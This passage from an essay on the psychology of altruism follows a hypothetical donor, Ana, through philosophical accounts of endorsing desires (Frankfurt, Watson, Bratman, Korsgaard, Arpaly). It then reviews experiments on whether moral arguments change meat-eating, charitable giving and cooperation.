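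None of these four proposals explains by itself how Ana's wish for respect could become a lasting concern for children, but they could work together. For example, guilt or a norm might keep her giving after the praise stops, and while she gives she goes on reading about the children. The tests show that each process can affect what people do or what they say they enjoy, but none of the tests followed people with a selfish motive over several years to see whether concern for someone else had replaced it.

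### Whether it matters that the concern began selfishly

A concern with a selfish history need not be selfish at all. Piccinini and Schulz classify desires in two ways, which makes this easier to see. One is by content, or whether the desire is about someone else's good, one's own good or neither. The other is by the mechanism that produced the desire. They call a mechanism egoistic if natural selection favoured it only because it helped its bearer to reproduce, and altruistic if selection favoured it at least partly because it helped others to reproduce.

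| What the person wants | Altruistic mechanism | Egoistic mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Another's good | Classical altruism | Non-classical altruism |
| Neither | Impersonal agency | Impersonal agency |
| Their own good | Egoism | Egoism |

An inborn tendency to want to soothe a crying baby would be an altruistic mechanism. The ability to learn from rewards, which even animals as simple as sea slugs have, is an egoistic mechanism. Internalising norms may be egoistic too, if it benefits people by sparing them the effort of working out each time whether following a norm is in their interest. Piccinini and Schulz's example of non-classical altruism is a soldier who comes to care about his comrades through training and combat. He wants what a brother might want for them, but the desire has a different origin. Someone who joins the same army for adventure and happens to protect people is an impersonal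 agent.

"Egoistic" refers to how the mechanism benefited the soldier's ancestors, not to any calculation by him that caring about his comrades would benefit him. Ana's history is selfish in the more ordinary sense that she set out to get something for herself. A person could have either kind of history without the other.

Piccinini and Schulz also say that a reward can strengthen a desire to help that a person has already had, but not one that has never occurred. If this is right, praise did not by itself turn Ana's wish for respect into a concern for children. She must have felt some concern at some point, perhaps while reading about a child who recovered, and the praise made it more likely to come back. That first concern may have come from an evolved disposition. So altruism adopted as a means may become an end only in people who are already capable of a little direct concern. This is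 a weaker claim than Allport's, since he wrote that children start life completely selfish.

They predict that if someone rewards a person's desire to help and strengthens her bonds with those she helps, she is likely to go on helping long after the encouragement stops. They did not test this. Under the simple learning model, her desire would then fade, so their prediction depends on the bonds, or something else, replacing the reward.

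Piccinini and Schulz suggest that the difference between altruism and egoism may matter less ethically than people suppose, because egoistic mechanisms can produce altruistic desires. This doesn't seem to follow. If Ana wants the children to live, and no belief about what she will gain sustains that desire, then the desire is psychologically altruistic. Its egoistic origin doesn't make it selfish, just as an adult can love reading for its own sake even if she started reading because a teacher gave her gold stars.

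The history of Ana's concern for others may still affect how she behaves. If she learned to care through her friend's praise, and her friend praised gifts that saved young children, she may feel strongly about toddlers with malaria and hardly at all about old people with cataracts. A concern she had reached by argument might be less uneven. Her old wish for respect may also survive beside the new concern. If her friend moved back and took up a fashionable charity that does little good, Ana would have to choose between winning her friend's respect and helping others. Her choice would be better evidence of what she wants now than how her concern began.

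## Whether endorsing an impulse changes its place among a person's goals

Ana ran to help the cyclist on an impulse she did not choose. On the way home, she thinks about the impulse for the first time and decides that she wants to be someone who runs to help strangers. She hopes she will run again if someone else crashes in front of her tomorrow.

Yesterday Ana had no opinion about her impulse to help, and now she approves of it. It is unclear whether her approval changes what she wants or what she will do. She may have the same impulse as before and a good opinion of it. Her approval could also give her another reason to help, put the impulse under her control, or replace it. Philosophers have mostly studied endorsement to explain free will or the authority of morality, but their accounts have different implications for Ana.

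### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it. Ana, however, wants her impulse to be what actually makes her act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

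He thinks that forming such a volition makes a desire more truly the person's own, but it need not make the desire stronger. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug, also wants to abstain, and wants his desire to abstain to win, but it never does. Ana, by contrast, sides with a desire that was already strong enough to move her, and she would have run to the cyclist even if she had thought the impulse was silly. In this respect she resembles an addict who is glad to be addicted. As Scanlon explains Frankfurt's view, the willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, since it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on.

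In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that being moved by a desire does not give a person a goal unless they accept the desire as their own. He imagines suddenly finding in himself a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but he does not accept it as his own, so killing his son is not one of his goals. The fact that a pistol would kill his son therefore gives him no reason to fire it.

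If this is right, endorsing an impulse changes its place among a person's goals, in Frankfurt's narrow sense of "goal". On the usual account of practical reasoning, Ana's goals include everything she wants for its own sake, whether or not she has thought about it. So if her impulse included a wish for the cyclist to be all right, that wish was one of her goals before she approved of it. Even in Frankfurt's sense, her approval may have changed little, because he thinks people accept most of their motives by default, without noticing.

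Approval has a larger role in Frankfurt's account of caring. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and takes steps to revive the desire if it fades. By contrast, someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb may be quite willing to do it but wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. If Ana cares about being quick to help, she will be bothered when she notices that she has started walking past people. Her approval may make her more likely to rescue someone ten years from now, even if it doesn't affect whether she does so tomorrow.

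### Judging that helping is worthwhile

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, thought Frankfurt had started in the wrong place. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on, and they often decide on something they had not wanted before. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would defend in a calm and honest moment. She also has desires that arise whether or not she values their objects. For example, a woman whose child will not stop crying may have a sudden urge to drown it in the bath, without thinking there is any reason to do so.

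A desire that comes from valuing something differs from other desires in its source. Watson points out that a single desire to eat may come from hunger, from wanting to be well nourished, and from the pleasure of eating. Ana's wish to help strangers could similarly come to have two sources, her response to seeing someone in trouble and her judgment that helping is worthwhile. Watson holds that to think something good is to want it, and that we would have reason to doubt a supposed value that never inclined anyone to act. So if Ana judges that helping strangers is worthwhile, she should be somewhat inclined to help even on a day when the sight of someone in trouble doesn't move her. If she isn't, perhaps she never made that judgment and was only feeling pleased with herself.

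This second source of motivation would give her a subgoal if she values helping for what it leads to. If she thinks strangers' well-being is worth wanting for its own sake, it would give her another ultimate desire, based on a judgement instead of an impulse.

Watson also notices that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. Most of us would be sorry to lose our hunger, even if tasteless capsules kept us well nourished. Ana may value her impulse in the same way. Perhaps, on the way home, she liked the fact that she had run without thinking. A reasoned decision to help strangers could not give her that, however many it helped.

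### Policies and tests

Ana's opinion of herself on one walk home might not last until morning. Michael Bratman gives time a larger role in his account of endorsement. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) begins from three features of adults. They reflect on their motives, they make plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as people who persist through time and carry projects to completion. Bratman thinks that to endorse a desire is, roughly, to have a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. He calls these self-governing policies.

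Ana might adopt the policy of counting a nearby stranger's injury as a reason to stop, even when she is late for work, but not as a reason to run into traffic without looking. Because the policy connects what she does this year with what she does next year, it arguably represents her better than a passing wish does. But it is hard to apply to an impulse that makes her run before she has thought. She would have to practise, as paramedics do, until she looked at the road without having to remind herself.

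Christine Korsgaard thinks that a desire gives a person a reason to act only if they can endorse it on reflection. When Ana notices an impulse to help someone in trouble, she can ask whether it is really a reason to help. Following Kant, Korsgaard says that Ana should ask whether she could make acting on the impulse a law for herself. What Ana can endorse will depend on how she thinks of herself, for example as a neighbour, a mother or one human being among others.

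Approving of a disposition in general is not enough for this test. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who could secretly destroy a valid will and so bring much-needed money to medical research. The lawyer disapproves of injustice, but she believes her disapproval rests on the harm injustice usually does, and that this injustice would do none. She may still feel terrible about destroying the will, but she would cure herself of the feeling if she could. Ana could be in a similar position if a stranger waved her down while she was driving a badly injured friend to hospital. She approves of her impulse to stop for strangers, but she would not think she should act on it then.

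In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel asks why a person who reflects has to decide anything. We notice that we are mortal without having to decide whether to be mortal. Ana could perhaps notice her impulse in the same way and let it take its course. Korsgaard can fairly answer that while the impulse is still pulling at Ana, letting it move her is something she does. This answer is weaker when Ana thinks about the impulse at home and nobody needs help, because she can then form an opinion of it without deciding to do anything.

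### Four things her approval might do

Suppose that Ana approves of her impulse for one reason only. She wants her town to be a place where people can rely on one another, and she believes that whenever someone helps a stranger, others become more willing to do the same. (This makes her colder than she probably is, but it keeps her other motives out of the way.) Her approval could have any of these effects:

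- Approval alone: she is glad to have the impulse, and nothing else changes.
- A second desire: she now also wants strangers to get help as a means to the kind of town she wants. This subgoal has the same object as the impulse and exists beside it.
- A gate: she lets the impulse move her only when she believes that helping will be good for the town, and otherwise she holds back.
- Replacement: she helps strangers only for the sake of the town, and the impulse has gone.

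We can tell these apart by taking away one thing at a time, much as in the rough test for whether a desire is a subgoal. First, a man slips on the ice in front of her while she is taking a medicine that leaves her unmoved by the sight of a stranger in pain. Then she stops taking the medicine, and the impulse comes back if she still had one. She reads convincing research showing that people do not copy those who help strangers, and again a man slips on the ice in front of her.

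| Effect of her approval | Does she help without the impulse? | Does she help without the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | No | Yes, from the impulse |
| A second desire | Yes, for the sake of the town | Yes, from the impulse |
| A gate | No, because nothing moves her to help | No, she feels the impulse but holds back |
| Replacement | Yes, for the sake of the town | No |

Each possible effect of her approval would give a different pair of answers, so we could tell from the two removals which effect it had, provided it had only one. Rough versions of these removals occur in ordinary life. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient and still fetch him water, which suggests that her kindness does not depend on impulse alone.

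Her approval could also have two effects at once. If Bratman is right, a policy of counting strangers' injuries as reasons to help might both limit when the impulse moves her and lead her to help when she feels nothing. If the policy rested on her belief about the town, she would help without the impulse but not without the belief, which is also how she would behave if the impulse had gone. To tell these cases apart, we would have to ask whether she still felt a pull towards the man on the ice.

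A person's policy about which impulses to act on can also fail to control what they do. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has decided not to act on his craving, but he takes the drug anyway. Ana's impulse acts quickly, so she may be halfway across the pavement within a second of the man's fall, before any policy has an effect.

Of the four effects, replacement has the least support from these philosophers. Kant's example of a man who has lost all sympathy and helps out of duty comes close, but sorrow, not approval, removed his sympathy.

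### Whether the impulse becomes a subgoal

Ana's impulse is an adaptation, and endorsing it does not necessarily make it a subgoal, even if it now serves her plans for the town. A subgoal depends on the belief that it serves something else. If her approval left the impulse as it was, or added a second desire, she would still run to the man on the ice after losing her belief about the town, because the impulse did not depend on that belief.

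If the belief acts as a gate, she still feels the impulse after she loses the belief, just as a dieter who refuses to eat between meals still gets hungry between them. She stops helping, which may make the impulse look like a subgoal, but only her willingness to act on it depended on the belief. If a subgoal has replaced the impulse, the subgoal leads her to help, and the impulse is no longer there.

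Endorsement can therefore give Ana a reasoned goal with the same object as her impulse, without turning the impulse into a subgoal. But *having* the impulse can become a subgoal. If she thinks it makes her useful, she may refuse a medicine that would dull it, or take a first-aid course so that she has less to fear when she acts on it. She then wants to keep the impulse as a means, a little like someone with one of Schmidtz's maieutic ends, although the impulse itself still makes her want the man on the ice to be all right.

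After years of this, she might have the impulse only because she approves of it. If she stopped approving, she would stop cultivating it, and it would slowly weaken. But her approval would then sustain the impulse only by leading her to cultivate it. When the man falls, her desire for him to get up is not based on anything she thinks about the town. Watson says in a footnote that people can cultivate appetites because they value them, but that the resulting desires can persist whatever they later come to value. He compares this to jumping from an aeroplane, where you can decide whether to jump but can't stop falling by changing your mind on the way down.

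### The regress

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt was that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If Ana's impulse is not fully her own until she wants to be moved by it, it is hard to see why that want should be her own until she has endorsed it too. Endorsing it would take a third-order desire, and so on. Frankfurt had used the word "wanton" for a person who does not care which of his desires wins. Watson asked why someone couldn't be a wanton about her second-order desires.

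Frankfurt's reply, in his 1971 essay, is that someone who commits herself decisively to a desire has no further question to settle. Watson called this arbitrary, because refusing to go up another level gives the present level no authority. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later accepted the criticism and admitted that his account of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

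Frankfurt then compared endorsing a desire to checking a sum. People stop checking when they are sure of the answer, and stopping is not arbitrary even though they could always check again. He later suggested that to endorse a desire, a person only has to be satisfied with it, meaning they have no urge to change it. Taylor objects in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that this version still rests on people's attitudes towards their own desires.

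The comparison with a sum works only because the person checking has grounds for being sure. Ana would need grounds for approving of her impulse, presumably things she thinks worthwhile, which brings Frankfurt's view close to Watson's. Watson has to explain why Ana's values are any more her own than her desires are. He says that she can reject some of her values only on the basis of others, so she cannot step back from all of them at once. This is plausible, but she could still reject any particular value, such as helping strangers. In 1987 Watson also conceded that people sometimes commit themselves wholeheartedly to things they do not judge best.

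The regress is a problem for the claim that approval makes an impulse Ana's own. It is a much smaller problem for the account of the four effects, which concern what moves her and when. A strong enough wish not to act on an impulse can stop her, even if that wish has no special authority.

### The capacity to endorse also evolved

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich compares people to robots that their genes built in order to get copied. He argues that fast, automatic systems produce much of our behaviour, and that the goals of these systems served our genes, sometimes against our own interests. We can also think slowly about what we want, and Stanovich urges us to use this ability to pursue our own interests when they conflict with the spread of our genes. On this account, when Ana approves of her impulse, she examines something she inherited and decides to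 keep it.

However, natural selection also produced the ability to reflect, as Yudkowsky's essay *Rebelling Within Nature* (2008) points out. People who rebel against their own nature still act in accordance with it, since they have nothing else to act from. Someone might conclude that Ana's approval is only one more evolved impulse, with no better claim than her other impulses to guide what she does.

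This does not follow, because selection may have produced the ability to reflect without fixing what Ana concludes when she uses it, as Singer argues about reasoning in general. Her approval also depends on things that don't affect the impulse. If she learned that her help had no effect on how other people behaved, she might think less of the impulse, but she would feel it just as strongly. If Yudkowsky is right, people could still overrule their impulses, but they would have to use some other part of their nature to do so.

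It is harder to say what standard she uses. Perhaps she approves of her sympathy because she admires sympathetic people, and she admires them because she is sympathetic. She would then be using her sympathy to justify itself. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson considered a similar worry, that our approval of a moral sense that favors kindness would be trivial if it came from that same moral sense. A creature whose moral sense favored malice might approve of its own moral sense too.

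Ana's approval of her impulse means more if she could have rejected it. She might have found that it made her help people who wanted to be left alone, or that she helped only those who made the most noise. Stanovich borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Similarly, Ana can use her sense of fairness to examine her sympathy, and then use another value to examine her sense of fairness. She can find faults this way even though she cannot examine everything at once.

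### Approving after the fact

Ana approved of running only after she ran, and perhaps she would have approved of whatever she had done. If she had stayed on the pavement, she might have told herself on the way home that untrained people only get in the way.

Watson describes desires that change a person's judgement while they last. The person thinks a thing is worth having only while she strongly wants it, and once calm she regrets that the desire influenced her. Watson thinks such cases make it hard to say what someone's values are. Ana was probably still excited when she walked home, so we should want to know whether she still says the same thing a month later.

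A person may approve of her impulse to help, but her approval could still be only a flattering story. A better check is whether it leads her to do anything the impulse would not. Suppose she stops to help a drunk man who disgusts her, because she has decided that she stops for people. Her approval has then begun to affect what she does, even if it started as a way to explain what she had already done. But she may be stopping only because she has told her friends that she is this sort of person, in which case her new subgoal serves her reputation.

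### Huckleberry Finn

Frankfurt, Watson and Korsgaard all hold that a person's approval plays an important part in making a motive her own. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* to argue that people can act well without approving of their motives. Huck, a boy in the American South before the Civil War, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from the woman who owns him, and he sets out to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck finds that he cannot tell them, and he lies to protect Jim. He decides that he is weak and wicked. Later he chooses to help Jim escape again, even though he believes he will go to hell for it.

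In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit for this. On her reading, his friendship with Jim has led him to see that Jim is a person like himself, and he acts on this even though he cannot put it into words and his stated beliefs contradict it. If she is right, a motive can be good and reflect well on a person even though he thinks it is bad.

Watson could reply that Huck's opinion about slavery is not really his own judgement. Attitudes that people absorb from their upbringing can look like values. Someone may say that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, while seeing no justification for staying married. But Huck does see a justification for turning Jim in, because he thinks that helping Jim wrongs a woman who never did him any harm. He would probably say so in a calm moment. Watson would then have to call Huck's help a lapse, which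 seems wrong, because it is the best thing he does.

Frankfurt's later work fits Huck's case better. He writes that a person may think an action is required of him and then find that he cannot do it. Frankfurt attributes many such inabilities to love, by which he means a concern for the good of someone or something for its own sake that we cannot simply choose to start or stop. He thinks that love provides our final ends and that we do not arrive at it by reasoning. If Huck loves Jim in this sense, then Jim's safety can be one of Huck's final ends despite Huck's opinion of himself. But Huck is not wholehearted, because he is divided about the motive he acts on.

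Huck's low opinion of his desire to keep Jim safe does not settle whether he is psychologically altruistic. But his help would have been more dependable if he had approved of that desire. Huck sees his sympathy as a weakness, so he has a reason to suppress it, and if he had suppressed it on the river, the two men would have taken Jim.

### Rejecting an impulse and still feeling it

People can also reflect on an evolved impulse and reject it. Suppose Ana helps decide which families receive money from a local hardship fund. She notices that she warms to applicants who share her accent, and she thinks accent should have no bearing on the decision. Natural selection may have given people a tendency to favour those who seem to belong to their own group, although Ana must have learned which accent to prefer. She rejects the preference but feels it again the following week.

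Watson contrasts two men who decide against sex. One chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him, but he still thinks sex has some value and that he is giving something up. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to satisfy them. Ana rejects her preference for an accent as the man who blames the devil rejects his desires. If her niece applied to the fund, Ana would be more like the man who chose celibacy. She would refuse to favour her niece, but she would think an aunt has some reason to, and she would feel she had let the girl down. Whether Ana is right to treat the two preferences so differently is part of the dispute about whether evolution counts against partiality.

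Frankfurt would say that Ana has refused to count her preference as a reason, however strongly she feels it. He adds that if she renounces it and struggles conscientiously against it, she is not responsible for its persistence or for what it makes her do. This seems too lenient, because she knows about the preference and could do something more effective than struggle against it in her head. She could take applications only in writing and ask a colleague to remove the names, which would keep the preference from affecting her decisions without changing how she feels about anyone.

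Ana still feels her preference for an accent after rejecting it, and people often find the same with other impulses they reject. This fits the view that endorsement adds a goal beside an impulse and leaves the impulse's original support in place. If endorsement replaced that support, withdrawing the endorsement should make the impulse disappear. The evidence is not conclusive, because Ana had never endorsed her preference, and an impulse that someone has endorsed and cultivated for twenty years might behave differently.

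Frankfurt thinks this kind of inner division is very common but threatens our well-being. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises the ideal of wholeheartedness, which treats a harmonious self as healthy and a consistent will as ethically best. Ana's case partly supports this criticism. She could become wholehearted by losing her preference, but dropping her objection to it would be easier. The applicants are better off if she stays uneasy and has the names removed than if she comes to accept favouring her own accent.

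## Whether moral argument changes how people behave

Ana believes that her friend's argument made her start giving, but people are often wrong about why they changed. Sympathy or a wish for her friend's approval may have influenced her more than the argument did. Researchers can avoid relying on people's own explanations by giving a moral argument to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups do.

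The three views of where altruism comes from predict different results:

- If reasoning only steers a concern that people already have, an argument should move those who feel some sympathy and leave the rest as they were.
- If accepting a conclusion can itself produce a desire, people who accept it should start to help even if they felt little before.
- If altruism can begin as a means, people may change at first to please a teacher or a friend. The change should then fade when the approval stops, unless they have come to hold the value as their own.

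Earlier research gave reason to expect that moral argument would not change behaviour at all. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had compared ethics professors with other professors and found that the ethicists were no better at giving to charity, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, but they reported eating it about as often.

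### Students who studied the ethics of meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) report an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half the students read an essay by James Rachels arguing that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other half read an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to the poor instead of spending it on luxuries. Each group discussed its reading for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film. The researchers later obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who had read Rachels to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

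The purchases in this table cost at least $4.99, a limit the researchers chose in order to leave out small snacks and drinks.

| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases containing meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases containing meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |
| Agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |

The first two rows measure behaviour, and the last only opinion. Students who studied the ethics of eating meat cut their meat purchases by about an eighth, with no sign of the effect fading over several weeks. Hardly any became vegetarian. Among the students with enough purchases to judge, only two clearly avoided meat after the class, and one of them had avoided it before.

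If the argument worked by convincing students, those who agreed with its conclusion should have bought much less meat than those who did not. The correlation between agreement and the share of purchases containing meat was only −0.13, so differences in opinion account for about 2% of the variation in that share. The true link may be stronger, because a few dozen receipts are a rough measure of what someone eats. But even students who said they planned to avoid factory-farmed meat did not differ greatly from the others in what they bought.

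The same experiment also tested an article by Singer, whose argument is much like the one Ana's friend gave her, and it did worse. Students who read the article were no more inclined than the others to call luxury spending unethical, and they were *less* inclined to say they planned to avoid it. They may have resented the challenge to their spending, or understood better than the others how much Singer was asking them to give up. The researchers did not measure whether anyone donated.

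One part of the experiment found no effect on behaviour. The university sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a good choice of vegan food, and 10% of the voucher purchases in each group were meatless. Only a third of the students used the voucher, so this is weak evidence against the receipt results. But the receipt results are also less certain because the researchers could not assign students to discussion groups entirely at random.

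### Argument, film and company

In addition to the argument, many students in the meat group had seen footage of factory farms. All their teaching assistants were vegetarians, and some told the students so. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had the largest effect and rational argument the smallest, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a larger part. The psychologist Nina Strohminger doubted that a single class could have such an effect, and suggested that if it did, another nudge might undo it.

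The three researchers tried to separate these influences in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time, 730 students read Rachels's essay and discussed it, but only half the discussion groups watched the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the rise was about as large in the groups that didn't watch the film. At the end of the class, the teaching assistants invited students to promise anonymously not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In the groups that had watched the film, 36% promised, compared with 41% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

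Schwitzgebel had attributed some of the original effect to the film, but students evidently changed their opinions and made promises without it. The film may still have affected what people ate. Among all students who took the class, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while it stayed constant in a comparison group. The fall was possibly greater among those who had seen the film, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, too few to settle this. They also chose the comparison group from students who had not enrolled in any of the three classes, who may have differed from the start.

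The promises give Schwitzgebel's suspicion about social influence more support. All the students had read the same essay, but 31% promised when their teaching assistants revealed that they were vegetarians, compared with 20% when they revealed that they were not. In one group a single student promised, and in another 11 out of 14 did. One teaching assistant reported that before she could leave the room, a student stood up and announced that they would promise, which seemed to encourage others. Ana might likewise have given less if she had read her friend's argument in a book.

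### Three years of meals

A few weeks of buying less meat would not show that students had made the value their own. The longest record comes from Occidental College in California, where Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, followed 213 students and more than 100,000 of their meals. Some economics classes heard a talk of about 50 minutes on what meat does to the climate and to people's health, while others did not. The researchers then compared how much more the first group's meat purchases fell than the second group's:

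| Period after the talk | Extra fall in the chance that a meal contained meat |
|---|---|
| First year | 4.6 percentage points |
| Second year | 6.4 percentage points |
| Third year | 9.7 percentage points |

The effect appears to grow partly because older students, who seem to have responded less to the talk, graduated. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the fall was 7.5 points in the first year and 9.7 in the third. In either case the effect did not fade, although nobody repeated the talk.

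According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, an earlier report on the first year found that meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54% right after the talk, then slowly returned to about their old level by the end of the year. That is hard to reconcile with a reduction that persisted for two more years. The researchers also assigned whole classes to hear the talk, and there were only ten, so a few unusual classes could have affected the result. The classes that heard the talk were already buying somewhat less meat before it.

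Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with altruism. For about 20 minutes of the talk, students learned that eating less meat could lower their risk of heart disease and some cancers. A student who ate less meat for her health would look the same in the records as one who did so for the sake of people harmed by climate change. The talk also came with a list of plant-based meals in the dining halls, and a student who ordered them for a few weeks might have kept doing so out of habit.

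Changes in what people intend to do are even harder to interpret. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) tested a 20-minute film in three randomised experiments. They found that people did not change what they ate, even after very large changes in their intentions.

### Arguments for giving money away

Donations are closer to what Ana does. Schwitzgebel, Chris McVey and Joshua May ran experiments in which participants read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both, or a control text such as a passage from a school physics book. In most of the experiments, participants then had a 10% chance of winning $10 and decided how much of it they would donate if they won. Schwitzgebel recalls in Nautilus that the stories raised donations but the arguments repeatedly did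 not.

A follower of Hume would expect this, but the arguments may just have been bad. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman therefore held a contest for arguments that would persuade people to donate. They tested five finalists on about 335 participants each, and compared their donations with those of 471 people who read the physics passage. All five arguments raised donations, by around 45% on average, so the earlier failures had shown only that some arguments do not move people.

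*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports a larger test, in which 8,982 online participants each read one of 90 arguments. Arguments were more effective if they mentioned children, described what a donation would do, or emphasised that a small sum could do a lot of good. It made less difference whether they answered counterarguments, appealed to the reader's self-interest, or pointed out that all people are equivalent.

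The last of these is surprising if Nagel or Singer is right about how reasoning moves people, because recognizing that persons are equal is supposed to carry them from their own concerns to a stranger's. The appeal to equality may have made little difference because most readers already believed in it. The writers also chose what to put in their arguments, so those that mentioned children may have been better in other ways too. But the features that worked best would help someone who already cared about children. From them she learns that there are children in need, what her money would do for them, and how little it would cost.

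In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested an argument that combined Singer's drowning child with an evolutionary explanation of why we favour victims who are near us. The argument persuaded people to donate, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an established emotional appeal built around a picture of one child. Emotion may still have contributed to the argument's effect, since a reader who follows it has to think about a child drowning in a pond.

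One of these experiments used hypothetical money, and the rest measured real choices about money. But the sums were small, people chose within minutes of reading, and nobody checked whether they gave anything the following month. Most participants were also giving away money they did not yet have and would probably never get, whereas Ana's friend had to persuade her to give up a tenth of her salary.

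### Thinking about one child and about millions

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic asked in 2007 whether thinking makes people more generous to those they cannot picture. They paid participants $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of people short of food in Africa. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 from those who read the statistics.

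The researchers told other participants about this bias before asking them to donate. These participants gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. If people reason their way to wider concern, learning about the bias might have raised donations for the millions to the amount that uninformed participants gave Rokia, but it did not. In another of the researchers' experiments, doing arithmetic beforehand also made people less generous to Rokia without making them more generous to the millions.

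Learning about the bias made these people more consistent, but they became so by giving less to the child they could picture. Ana could have done the same if she had wanted only consistency.

These results now look doubtful. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the first experiment online with about a thousand people. They reported in 2023 that people did not give more to the identified child and that learning about the bias made no difference. The original results may have depended on the setting or the participants, or they may have been a fluke.

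### Whether quick decisions are more cooperative

If concern for others is an impulse and selfishness comes from calculation, people should be kinder when they have no time to think. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported evidence for this in 2012. In one of their experiments, each member of a group of four got 40 cents and could keep it or put some into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each cent put in gave half a cent to every member, including the person who contributed it. People who had to decide within ten seconds put in more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

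Twenty-one laboratories repeated this experiment in 2017 with more than 3,500 participants. Across all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limit, as in the original analysis, those under pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more.

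The two analyses probably give different results because one excludes people who missed the ten-second limit. If people who want to cooperate decide quickly while those tempted to keep the money hesitate, many of the hesitant ones will miss the limit. Excluding them leaves a more generous group, even if the time limit did not change anyone's choice.

Rand combined 67 studies in 2016 and found that when cooperating could not benefit people, they cooperated about 17% more if researchers encouraged intuition instead of deliberation. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues analyzed 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found a smaller effect overall. They could not detect any effect once they excluded six experiments that had urged people to rely on emotion. Participants told to follow their feelings may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see, so I would not rely much on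 those six.

In any case, how quickly a person acts doesn't reliably show where their motive came from. Rand attributes quick cooperation largely to habits people learn where cooperating benefits them, and a trained paramedic responds as fast as Ana did without training. People can also act quickly on a reasoned value once they have held it long enough.

### Effective altruists and organ donors

Researchers can also study people who already help strangers a great deal. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 controls from the general population. Effective altruists belong to a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, so they resemble Ana on her way to the bank. The organ donors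 are closer to Ana on her way to the cyclist, though they had much longer to think than she did.

The researchers gave everyone a battery of tests and questionnaires. In this table, "higher" and "lower" mean a significant difference from the controls.

| | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for people in trouble | Similar | Higher |
| Awareness of their own emotions | Similar | Higher |
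| Psychopathic traits | Similar | Lower |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | Lower | Similar |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | Higher | Similar |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Higher | Lower |
| Avoiding common errors of judgement | Higher | Higher |

The groups did not differ significantly in their empathy for outsiders, their belief that people can become more empathic, their ratings of their own reasoning, or their willingness to change their minds.

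The effective altruists reported giving away 15.6% of their income, the organ donors 10.5% and the controls 3.7%. Both groups of altruists also reported volunteering more than twice as much as the controls. So people with quite different strengths can give a lot to strangers. The effective altruists were no more empathic than ordinary people, which is evidence against the view that unusual generosity needs unusual sympathy. They may still need some sympathy, though, and an ordinary amount may be enough if they use reasoning to direct it.

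Law and colleagues then combined several measures into one score for empathy and another for reasoning. Within each group, they tested whether each score predicted seven kinds of altruism, controlling for the other score. The table lists the groups in which a higher score was associated with significantly more altruism.

| Measure | Empathy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Approving of people who help distant strangers when this does more good | Effective altruists | Effective altruists, controls |
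| Choosing money for others over a smaller sum for oneself | Effective altruists, controls | None |
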